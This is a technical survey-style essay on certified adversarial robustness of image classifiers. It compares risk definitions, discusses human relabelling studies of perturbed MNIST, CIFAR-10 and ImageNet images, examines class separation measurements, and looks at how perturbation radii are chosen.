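Constant-in-the-ball risk is the same for the perfect classifier and the network that is wrong on one input in twelve. It is exactly 0.2 for every classifier that switches once from B to A, at any point from 0.65 to 0.85. Constant-in-the-ball risk and exact-in-the-ball risk can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. If 0.8 were the only input that ever occurred, the one-input network would have a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 and an exact-in-the-ball risk of 1, while the perfect classifier would have risks of 1 and 0, respectively.

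*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) approximates exact-in-the-ball risk as the sum of three probabilities: that the classifier is wrong at x; that it is right at x but within r of its own boundary; and that it is right at x and near only the true boundary. This gives the correct value of 0.283 for the one-input network, but 0.2 instead of 0 for the perfect classifier. The approximation assumes that the neighbourhoods of the two boundaries rarely overlap, but in an accurate classifier they overlap almost completely.

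With more input dimensions, a classifier can keep its answer over long distances while errors lie close by. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that return 1 when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the correct rule lists four bits and the learned rule lists those four plus sixteen others. On uniformly random strings, the learned rule is right about 94% of the time, because both rules usually return 0. Changing the learned rule's answer takes about ten bit flips on average. But reaching an error takes only about two, because flipping the zeros among the correct rule's four bits makes the correct answer 1 while the learned rule still returns 0. This failure is realistic because FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces such overlong lists for many correct rules.

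### Which classifier is best as the radius grows

The two risks also favour different classifiers, and the difference grows with the radius. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that two inputs must be more than 2r apart if a classifier is locally robust at both for radius r and gives them different answers. Otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within r of both, and the classifier would have to give it both answers.

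In the one-input example, a classifier that passes the constant-in-the-ball test at some inputs of each class must fail it throughout a gap at least 2r wide. A classifier that fails on all of one class has a risk of at least 0.25, the share of inputs in class A. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 2r or 0.25, whichever is smaller. The perfect classifier achieves it up to a radius of 0.125. Beyond that, every classifier with the lowest risk answers B up to 0.75 + r, so it is wrong on every input between 0.75 and that point. At a radius of 0.25 or more, only the classifier that always answers B has the lowest risk.

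Under exact-in-the-ball risk, the perfect classifier has a risk of 0 at every radius. As the radius grows, each mistake counts against more of the points around it. Once the ball covers the whole interval, a classifier that is wrong anywhere has a risk of 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) describes the same contrast in general. When the ball covers the whole input space, a constant function minimises constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true labelling minimises exact-in-the-ball risk.

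A constant function can have lower risk than the correct function even at the smallest possible radius. In one example, an alarm should sound only when all three of its sensors are on, the eight sensor combinations are equally likely, and the radius is one flipped sensor. The correct alarm fails the constant-in-the-ball test when all three sensors are on and when exactly one is off, which covers four of the eight combinations, so its risk is 1/2. An alarm that never sounds fails only when all three are on, so its risk is 1/8. Gourdeau proves that, at this radius and with uniform inputs, never answering 1 has lower risk than the correct rule for every rule of this kind.

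Training for robustness at too large a radius can therefore push a classifier away from the correct answers. A classifier with a higher certified score is not always more correct, though this doesn't make its certificate invalid.

### Robustness at every input

As the previous section showed, a classifier on a connected domain cannot be locally robust at every input unless it is constant. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) conclude from this, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-trivial classifier on real-valued inputs, and that any VNN-COMP result indicating that a network is robust must be wrong.

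The impossibility result is sound, but their conclusion does not apply to certificates for particular inputs, as one of their own examples shows. They train a linear classifier on five points, and it switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The training input nearest the switch is 0.7. A certificate at 0.7 for radius 0.005 would cover the interval from 0.695 to 0.705, and the classifier answers 1 throughout that interval because the switch lies below it.

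The definition they criticise, quoted from earlier work, requires that for any input one can easily obtain a guarantee that the answer is constant within "some set" around it. They formalise this with a single radius for all inputs. The wording also allows the radius to shrink near a boundary, in which case their classifier fails only at the switching point itself. Reported results are usually much weaker than this definition requires. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), for instance, defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the share of the dataset's inputs that are certifiably robust.

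Part of the objection still holds, because certificates for a test set guarantee nothing about later inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva add that a distribution estimated from data makes some inputs unlikely but does not rule them out. One remedy is to compute a certificate for each new input. Leino and colleagues design their networks for this, using Lipschitz bounds computed in advance.

Robustness at every input would be a poor goal, because the correct label itself changes between some nearby inputs. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) verify a weaker property that applies only to confident answers.

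### How much probability lies near a boundary

Defenders of the usual approach can reply that the boundary problem rarely matters, because few real inputs lie near a boundary. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) does not count a pair of similar inputs as adversarial if they truly belong to different classes. It also states that a well-trained classifier very rarely has a large share of test inputs around its boundary. Leino and colleagues likewise hope that only points unlike the data will lie near the boundary.

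The reply works if no input that can occur lies within r of a change in the true class. The true class is then constant on the ball of radius r around each input that can occur, so the constant and exact risks are equal. A boundary with probability zero does not guarantee this. In the one-input example, the boundary is the single point 0.75, which a uniform random input hits with probability zero, yet 20% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it.

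Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, call this share the margin rate. It works like the probabilistic Lipschitzness of the previous section, but uses the answers of the most accurate possible classifier in place of the true classes. They prove that if the margin rate is at most 1%, the most accurate classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk within one percentage point of the best achievable, and a classifier with the lowest such risk has an error rate within one point of the best achievable. If each input has only one correct class, the two classifiers also disagree on at most 1% of inputs. But they also construct a distribution with well-separated classes for which a radius even slightly too large makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

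With many dimensions, nearly every input can be close to a boundary. Diochnos and colleagues prove a result of this kind for uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, flipping about 1.17√n bits is enough to turn half of all strings into errors, whatever the classifier or the task. For n = 10,000 this is 117 bits, and 234 bits are enough for 99% of strings. The proof depends only on the size of the set of errors, so if 1% of strings belong to some class, half of all strings are likewise within 117 flips of a member of that class.

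Diochnos and colleagues do not claim these bounds for images, which are not uniformly random strings. Whether the reply holds for images depends on the dataset. Gourdeau considers it generally reasonable for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs look very different, but less so for MNIST, where a few strokes could turn some digits into an 8 and some 1s and 7s are hard to tell apart.

### Why constant-in-the-ball risk remains the standard

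Diochnos and colleagues recommend the exact-in-the-ball definition as the default, and Gourdeau and colleagues also use it, but most work on robustness uses the constant-in-the-ball version. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which the network gives the original correct label throughout the ball. This equals 1 minus the constant-in-the-ball risk on the test set. The share of images for which attacks find no counterexample is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

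The practical reason is that this risk requires only one known label per ball. Exact-in-the-ball risk requires the correct class of every input in the ball, as Li and colleagues point out. For an 8-bit image of 28 by 28 pixels, a ball of radius 1/255 can contain 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴, which is too many to label. A verifier can analyse the network's answers on all these images together because the network's weights give a formula for them, but there is no such formula for the true labels of photographs.

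More data from the same source may not help either. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input that occurs are equal. The true label could be the first bit or the second. These two labellings agree on all the data, however much is collected, but disagree if either bit is flipped. Any classifier must therefore differ from at least one of them somewhere in every ball of radius 1, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is at least 1/2 under at least one of the two. Choosing between them requires knowing what the bits mean or having labels for inputs that never occur naturally.

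Certified accuracy can still support a claim about correctness if there is a bound on how often the true class changes within the radius. By the second inequality above, the share of inputs for which the network is right on the whole ball is at least the certified accuracy minus the share whose ball contains a change of true class. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the first section had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255. If the true class changed within that radius for at most 5% of the test images, the network would be right throughout the ball for at least 61.04% of them. The 5% is only an illustration, and a real figure has to come from studying the images and their classes.

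## Images that are close in pixels but differ in meaning

Researchers study how often the true class changes within a ball by altering images and asking people what they see. They have found digits and photographs that people classify differently after changes within commonly used radii. A network that still gives such an image its original label makes an invariance error, the opposite of the sensitivity error in a usual adversarial example.

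In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues count an invariance error only if the changed image clearly belongs to another class, which excludes images that have turned into noise.

### Different pictures with the same scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance errors without limiting how much the image could change. They built a reversible network, which converts an image into class scores and leftover numbers that don't affect its answer, and can turn both back into the image. They combined the scores of one image with the leftover numbers of another and ran the network backwards. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but had exactly the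 scores of the first.

The reversible network's error rate was 29.5%, close to that of ordinary networks, so these failures did not come from a poor classifier. A search on an ordinary network also produced pictures with different content and nearly identical scores. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failures to the standard training objective, which encourages a network to find enough evidence to pick the right class but not to use all the evidence.

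Without a limit on distance, the same picture can be either kind of error. A picture of a dog that the network classifies as a cat is an invariance error if it was made from a cat photograph, and a sensitivity error if it was made from a dog photograph. An attacker could even pick an ordinary digit that the network misclassifies as an 8 and present it as an altered 8. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require the change to stay within a radius. If an invariance error lies inside a certified ball, the certificate guarantees the wrong label for that image.

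A classifier can be very robust to small pixel changes and still miss a change in meaning. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) describes one that rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Most pixels are already close to black or white, so changes well below 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image. But adding faint strokes, for example at a brightness of 0.4, can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader. Rounding deletes those strokes, so the classifier receives the same 1 as before.

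### When a distance agrees with the labels

Errors of both kinds can arise because pixel distances rank images differently from people. Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance d agrees with the true labelling f if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever f(x₁) = f(x) and f(x₂) ≠ f(x).

A distance that always places an image closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance for digits, one could keep a single labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. The nearest example would always be from the image's own class, so ten labelled images would be enough to classify every digit perfectly. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define such a distance as 0 between inputs of the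 same class and 1 between inputs of different classes.

This definition requires much more than a certificate needs. In the one-input example where the correct class changes from B to A at 0.75, the input 0.7 is closer to 0.8, which is in class A, than to 0, which is in its own class. Ordinary distance therefore fails the definition even on a trivial task. A certificate at 0.7 can still be a sound guide to correctness if its radius is below 0.05.

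The disagreement limits what any radius can achieve. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of another class. If a network is right at x and locally robust for a radius above ε*(x), it gives that input the same label as x, which is an invariance error. With a smaller radius, the certificate doesn't cover more distant inputs of the same class, and the network may get those wrong. At x = 0.7, for example, ε*(x) is 0.05, although class B extends down to 0.

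Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changes the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this distance is enough to change 361 of the 150,528 values from 0 to 1, or to shift every value by about 0.05. A ball that includes all the invisible noise of this size also includes the pineapple image. The same will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

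### Redrawing digits inside a certified ball

To test robust networks, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits without using the classifiers they meant to test. For each test image, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other classes to find a close match. For L0 changes, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters, copied different combinations of clusters into the test image, and used a generative model to choose the result that looked most like the new digit. The successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For L∞ changes, the program moved each pixel towards its value in the matching image by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

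Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. The raters were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so the originals were easy to read. L0 alterations succeeded for 55% of the images. At an L∞ radius of 0.3, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the hand-made ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

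The researchers then tested a network proven to give the original MNIST label for at least 87% of images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations at that radius, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the human raters' label 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched the raters' label 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

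We can learn little about this particular network from these two agreement figures. If people relabelled 37% of one set and 88% of the other, a classifier that never changed its answer would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. Any network with as many certificates at this radius would do about as badly. The previous section's lower bound, certified accuracy minus the share of balls containing a change of class, is negative here (87% minus 88%), so it guarantees nothing about correctness throughout the balls. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, but it is a minimum for those digits, since a more skilful editor might have succeeded with the remaining six.

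All the networks designed for robustness in the comparison also did worse than the undefended network at both radii, though the numbers of digits are small. On the digits whose labels had changed at radius 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained for robustness at that radius never did.

### Training at larger radii

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network robust. For each training image, an attack searches the surrounding ball for an image that the network misclassifies, and the network then trains on that image with the original label. If that image actually belongs to another class, the network learns a wrong label.

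Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at radii up to 0.4 and found that larger radii led to less agreement with people on the altered digits. A network trained at 0.3 gave the original label for 92% of images attacked at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4, so its robustness ended near the training radius. Invariance errors, in which a network ignores a meaningful change, increased even beyond that radius. Training at 0.2 was enough to increase them on digits altered by 0.3 or more. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against much larger changes that leave a network's answer the same, but on these digits, training for robustness made such errors more common.

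Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same effect with their own networks. After ordinary training, a network's labels matched people's on 80% of 100 hand-made digits from the earlier study. Adversarial training at 0.3 reduced this to 57.9%, while accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 88.9%. They then asked ten people to label 500 digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered. Including these digits in adversarial training raised agreement with people on the hand-made digits to 71%, but lowered accuracy on attacked images to 79%.

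### Features that are too robust

These networks classify ordinary test digits accurately even though they ignore changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by noting that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an endless supply of them might never include one of the altered images. A network can therefore fit the training data at a radius larger than the distance at which people start to see another digit.

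For such a network to also do well on new data, the dataset must contain "overly robust features", which predict the label in the dataset even after large changes but don't determine the class. In a mathematical example, the class z is +1 or −1, and the sign of a first feature, x₁ = z/2, determines the class. A second feature, x₂, is also +1 or −1. Across all cases, x₂ matches z only slightly more than half the time, but whoever prepared the dataset removed unusual cases, and x₂ matches z in about 99% of those that remain.

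A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is then 99% accurate. No L∞ change below 1 can reverse that sign, so the classifier is locally robust at every data point for a radius of 0.99. But lowering x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, a change of 0.6, reverses the true class. The ball around every data point therefore contains an error, even though the classifier has almost perfect robust accuracy by the usual measure.

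In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a robust feature that doesn't define the digit. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and still does so after L∞ changes of 0.4, but having many bright pixels is not what makes an image an 8.

Designers who know that a feature is irrelevant can use data augmentation, varying the feature at random during training so that the network cannot rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits slightly before attacking them. High robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, as expected if some of the attacked images really belong to another class. The networks' labels for the altered digits also matched people's labels more often, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

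### People and attacked photographs

A radius of 0.4 is much larger than those normally used for photographs. The larger of the usual CIFAR-10 radii, 8/255, is about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other image dataset had networks that were robust at large radii.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked CIFAR-10 test images with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their network, the most robust on this benchmark at the time, still gave the original label for 73.71% of the 10,000 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those,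 about 280 images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Most of the others were too unclear to show any class.

If people labeled all the remaining attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A separate extrapolation from networks of different sizes predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can't be solved as it stands, because some attacked images no longer fit their labels. Leaving out the 727 images raises their network's score to 79.49%.

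The study is small, and its raters knew the project. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so the attacks don't explain the whole gap between 90% and 100%. The strongest evidence is the roughly 280 images that misled both people and the network, which suggest that the apparent class changes within 8/255 for at least 2.8% of test images. This is only a minimum, because the attack was designed to fool a network and nobody relabelled the attacked images that failed to fool it. It therefore can't provide the maximum needed for the inequality in the previous section.

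These images are also not invariance errors for the network under attack, because its answer changed. If people now see a dog and the network now answers "dog", the network is right, but the benchmark counts a failure. It would have passed a network that wrongly kept its original answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports two similar cases from CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. Given a short list of classes, a lecture audience mostly agreed with the network that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. The evidence is anecdotal, but both alterations were also within 8/255.

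Larger photographs show the effect more strongly, though at a larger radius. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet pictures by an L2 distance of up to 30 and showed each one for a fifth of a second to people, who chose among nine kinds of animal. When a robust network guided the changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. Changes aimed at a particular animal made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Neither random noise of the same size nor changes designed to fool an ordinary network had such an effect.

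The distance of 30 is ten times the radius at which the guiding network was trained, so these pictures don't refute certificates at the training radius. They do show that testing people with random noise can make a ball seem safe even when it contains many images of other classes.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found evidence that robust training does not by itself put class boundaries where people put them, even though attacks on robust networks can also change what people see. They used 1,008 generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks gave different answers, and sixty people chose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50% because exactly one network in each pair could match a given choice, but no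 network did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks allowed a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They matched people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures don't lie in small balls around known photographs, so they are not evidence of false certificates.

### Counterexamples that look right

A verifier that finds a counterexample reports that the network is not robust, even if the network's new label fits the altered image. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They allow an image to have several acceptable labels, such as 1 and 7 for an unclear digit. A counterexample x′ is a false positive if the network assigns it a label that is acceptable for x′, and a true positive otherwise. In one of their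 examples, the verifier changed a 0 into something resembling a 6, and the network classified it as a 6.

Afzal and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at L∞ radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03, using about 1,000 images each time. This produced thousands of counterexamples, too many for experts to check, so they used a group of other networks instead, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. They accepted a label if about 30% of the group predicted it, and lowered the threshold if no label reached it.

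The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. Those figures match only one network and radius from each dataset. Pooling all the published counts gives 5.7% and 3.4%. The researchers also checked by hand the counterexamples from those two cases:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the group | 48 | 12 |
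| Of these, true positives on inspection | 13 | 4 |
| False positives that the group missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives after correction | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives the corrected MNIST rate as 12.86%, but its counts and its true-positive rate of 88.63% both imply 11.4%. The group of networks was a poor substitute for people, finding only 35 of the 79 false positives for MNIST and 8 of the 35 for CIFAR-10.

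Afzal and colleagues then changed the verifier's query. If the group accepts both 1 and 7 for the original image, the verifier must search for a nearby input that the network labels as neither. For the hand-checked MNIST network at 0.03, this reduced the false-positive rate to 3.2%, but the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. For most images with a misleading counterexample, the verifier found a different counterexample, such as a 7 that the network called an 8.

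The paper concludes that ordinary local robustness can be too strict and can stop verifiers from approving trustworthy networks. The results support this for only a few images, as the share with a proof rose from 28% to 30% across all six MNIST tests. The new proofs are also weaker, because they allow the network to answer either 1 or 7 anywhere in the ball, even where a person would accept only one.

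### Whether smaller radii solve the problem

For MNIST, these failures come mostly from choosing radii that are too large. At a radius of 0.4, a black background can brighten to 0.4 and a white stroke can darken to 0.6, which makes strokes easy to hide or add. At 0.5, every image can turn into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be locally robust at two images that it labels differently. Reducing the radius from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the success rate of hand-made alterations from 88% to 26%.

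Some radii used for photographs are also plainly too large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that people often assign different classes to images that are close in Lp distance. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 images in that study differed by 25/255, yet other researchers have tried to train networks to be robust at 32/255.

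Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat pixel changes of 8/255 as safe for CIFAR-10. They say that changes of 16/255 partly alter what some images show, and changes of 32/255 often alter the class. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one standard method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%, and slightly lowered its accuracy on images attacked at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss to training on images such as a frog that an attack has made look partly like a deer but that is still labelled "frog". They propose training the network to give a mixture of answers for such images. Because they have no human labels for these mixtures, they use the network's own answer to a still larger change as a guide, so the method depends on the network already being roughly right.

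Bartoldson and colleagues found images that misled people at a radius of 8/255, which others had judged safe. Inspecting a few attacked images is not enough to determine whether a radius is safe, because the result depends on the attack. Lowering the radius also means that the certificate covers fewer of the harmless changes the network should ignore. If the original digit could be either a 1 or a 7, no radius is small enough to give the ball around it a single correct class.

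Tramèr and colleagues argue that robust training does harm even at cautious radii, because networks trained at radii below 0.1 made more invariance errors than undefended ones. But those errors occurred on digits altered by 0.3 or 0.4, well outside the balls that a certificate at 0.1 would cover. They are a reason to doubt that robust training is a general solution, but they don't make a certificate at 0.1 misleading.

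At 2/255, the smaller of the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the reply may well be correct. The relabelling studies of CIFAR-10 used changes of about 8/255 or more, so they neither found class changes at 2/255 nor bounded how common they are. A single altered image that people relabel shows that a ball contains another class, but failing to find such an image doesn't rule one out.

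## Distances between classes and the choice of radius

The strongest evidence for proximity in images comes from measuring the distance between differently labelled images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that this distance is at least three times the usual radius in four standard datasets. They also proved that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

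### Measured separations

A distribution of inputs is r-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius less than r around two such inputs cannot overlap, so no point in them needs two different labels.

Nobody can check this for every image that could occur, so Yang and colleagues checked the datasets. For each training image and each test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The smallest L∞ distances were:

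| Dataset | Usual radius | Training to training | Test to training | r ÷ usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In the last column, r is half the smaller distance. The paper summarizes the separation as 3 to 7 times the usual radius, but that range uses the full distance and doesn't fit Restricted ImageNet, where the ratio is 36.

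These figures exclude a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, which would make the separation zero. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images because of this duplicate and one very noisy example. From Restricted ImageNet they excluded three duplicated pictures, each labelled both "cat" and "dog", and two noisy ones. Removing close pairs raises the measured minimum, but the duplicates were label errors and there were very few of them.

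### Why separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues' proof constructs the classifier. For each class i, let dist(x, i) be the distance from x to the nearest input of that class that can occur. The class's score is

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, i) / r,

and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most t/r, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1/r. If x can occur and belongs to class y, its score for y is 0, and its score for every other class is at least 2 because those classes are at least 2r away. At any point less than r from x, the score for y is below 1 and the other scores are above 1, so the classifier outputs y. At a distance of exactly r, two scores can tie at 1.

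For example, suppose the only inputs that occur are 0 and 0.2 in class A, and 0.8 and 1 in class B. The classes are 0.6 apart, so r = 0.3. At 0.2 the scores are 0 for A and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for B. At 0.4 they are 0.67 and 1.33, so the classifier still outputs A, and at 0.5 they tie.

For r-separated data, the lowest achievable constant-in-the-ball risk is therefore zero at every radius below r. This is a good argument against the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets. Yang and colleagues supported the argument by training networks with access to the test images. These networks kept the right label under attack for at least 99.9% of images in MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained without the test images did so for 52.3%.

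### Why the classifier is hard to find

Building the theorem's classifier requires knowing every input that can occur. With only a training set, the same rule gives a nearest-neighbour classifier. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* that this classifier, using L∞ distance, misclassifies 21% of MNIST test images and 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. (Their table labels these figures "accuracy", but their text calls them error rates, which is the only reading that makes sense.) A test image can be far from every other class and still be farther from the training images of its own class. In all five datasets they measured, some images of the same class were 1.0 apart, the largest L∞ distance possible.

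Park and colleagues show that nearest-neighbour classification works badly on pixels, and they conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in pixel space. Their result doesn't contradict a theorem about whether some robust classifier exists, because it covers only nearest-neighbour classification.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, explain why learning a robust classifier may take so much data. They study linear classifiers trained on n examples with d coordinates. When the gap between classes is only just wide enough for the radius, robust error can be at least of order d/n, although ordinary error falls as fast as 1/n. If the gap is wider by a fixed margin, robust error also falls as 1/n, whatever the dimension.

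Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a more extreme case. Each input has many large features, equal to +1 or −1, and one tiny feature, equal to +δ or −δ. The label can be determined either from the sign of the tiny feature or by applying an arbitrary rule to the large features. A learner can classify perfectly using only the tiny feature, but a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, which takes a number of examples exponential in the number of features.

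### What lies between the samples

Prach and Lampert's construction also shows why separated samples don't guarantee proximity. Two samples with different labels must differ in at least one large feature, so they are at least 2 apart, and a robust classifier exists for every radius below 1. But suppose δ is 0.01 and the tiny feature determines the true class. Changing that feature from 0.01 to −0.01 then changes the class, so every ball of radius 0.02 around a sample contains an input of the other class. As in Gourdeau and colleagues' example with two equal bits, the data don't determine whether the large features or the tiny one define the class.

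The four-point example has the same problem. Its samples would be identical if the true class changed at 0.3 instead of 0.5. In that case, the classifier's certificate at 0.2 for radius 0.25 would still be valid, but its answers from 0.3 to 0.45 would be wrong. Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a high constant-in-the-ball risk but doesn't limit exact-in-the-ball risk.

The measured distance between classes can show that a radius is too large, but not that it is small enough. The closest differently labelled training images in MNIST are 0.737 apart. The true class must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and that point is within 0.369 of at least one of the two images. A radius larger than 0.369 is therefore too large for at least one of them. The class could also change much closer to either image, and measuring the distance between them would not reveal it.

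MNIST passes the separation test at a radius of 0.3, but people can still change a digit's class within that radius, as they did for about a quarter of the digits in Tramèr and colleagues' study. Both are possible because L∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most. Two scanned digits nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so they are almost 1 apart even if both are 3s. An alteration of at most 0.3 can't turn a black pixel white, but it can fade the old strokes and add grey ones all over the image. People can read the result as a new digit, although it is not a scanned image and is far from the scanned images of that digit. Every test image is at least 0.812 from any training image with a different label, so the altered image is still at least 0.512 from every training image of its new digit.

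Yang and colleagues also measured the separation after assigning labels at random. It fell to 0.231 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10, still more than twice the usual radii of 0.1 and 0.031. Those two datasets therefore pass the test even with random labels, mainly because no two images are very close. The result for SVHN is more informative because its separation fell to 0.012 with random labels, far below the required 0.062. SVHN therefore passes with its real labels only because its closest images tend to share a class.

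### How people choose a radius

Most researchers choose a radius by convention. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and the usual radii for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet to match recent papers. Prach and Lampert use 36/255 for L2 distance because it is common. Shared radii make results comparable, but the reasons for choosing them may have little to do with the true labelling. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, uses 8/255 for every dataset except MNIST, where it uses 0.3 because the task is easier and needs larger changes to be challenging. This choice is based on difficulty for networks, which does not measure how far a digit can change before it becomes another digit.

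*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also describes past choices as arbitrary and proposes a rule. It defines an attack's success rate at radius ε as

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (ordinary accuracy),

and picks the radius that gives a chosen rate. If a classifier is 90% accurate and an attack reduces this to 45%, the rate is 0.5. The rule is consistent across datasets, but it depends on the classifier. A more robust classifier receives a larger radius, even though the correct classes haven't moved.

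Sensor noise can give a reason for choosing a particular radius that doesn't depend on the network. Suppose the thermometer in the earlier alarm example can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C. At a true temperature of 80 °C, the readings run from 79.5 to 80.5, and the alarm, which should sound above 90 °C, should stay silent for all of them. A radius of 0.5 covers every reading the thermometer could give. At 89.8 °C the readings run from 89.3 to 90.3, and at 90.2 °C they run from 89.7 to 90.7. A reading of 90 could come from either temperature, so no classifier can always be right. The application needs a radius large enough to cover the noise, but the distance to the class boundary limits how large the radius can safely be.

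Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, instead set the radius to half the measured separation. They add random noise up to that size to the test inputs and report the relative change in accuracy. They argue that any loss is avoidable in principle, because the balls around different classes don't overlap. For CIFAR-10 the method gives a radius of 27/255. In Sharif and colleagues' study, people often gave altered images a different class at a slightly smaller radius, 25/255. Random noise seldom forms a new object, so this is less of a problem for the noise test, but 27/255 would be a bad radius for a certificate.

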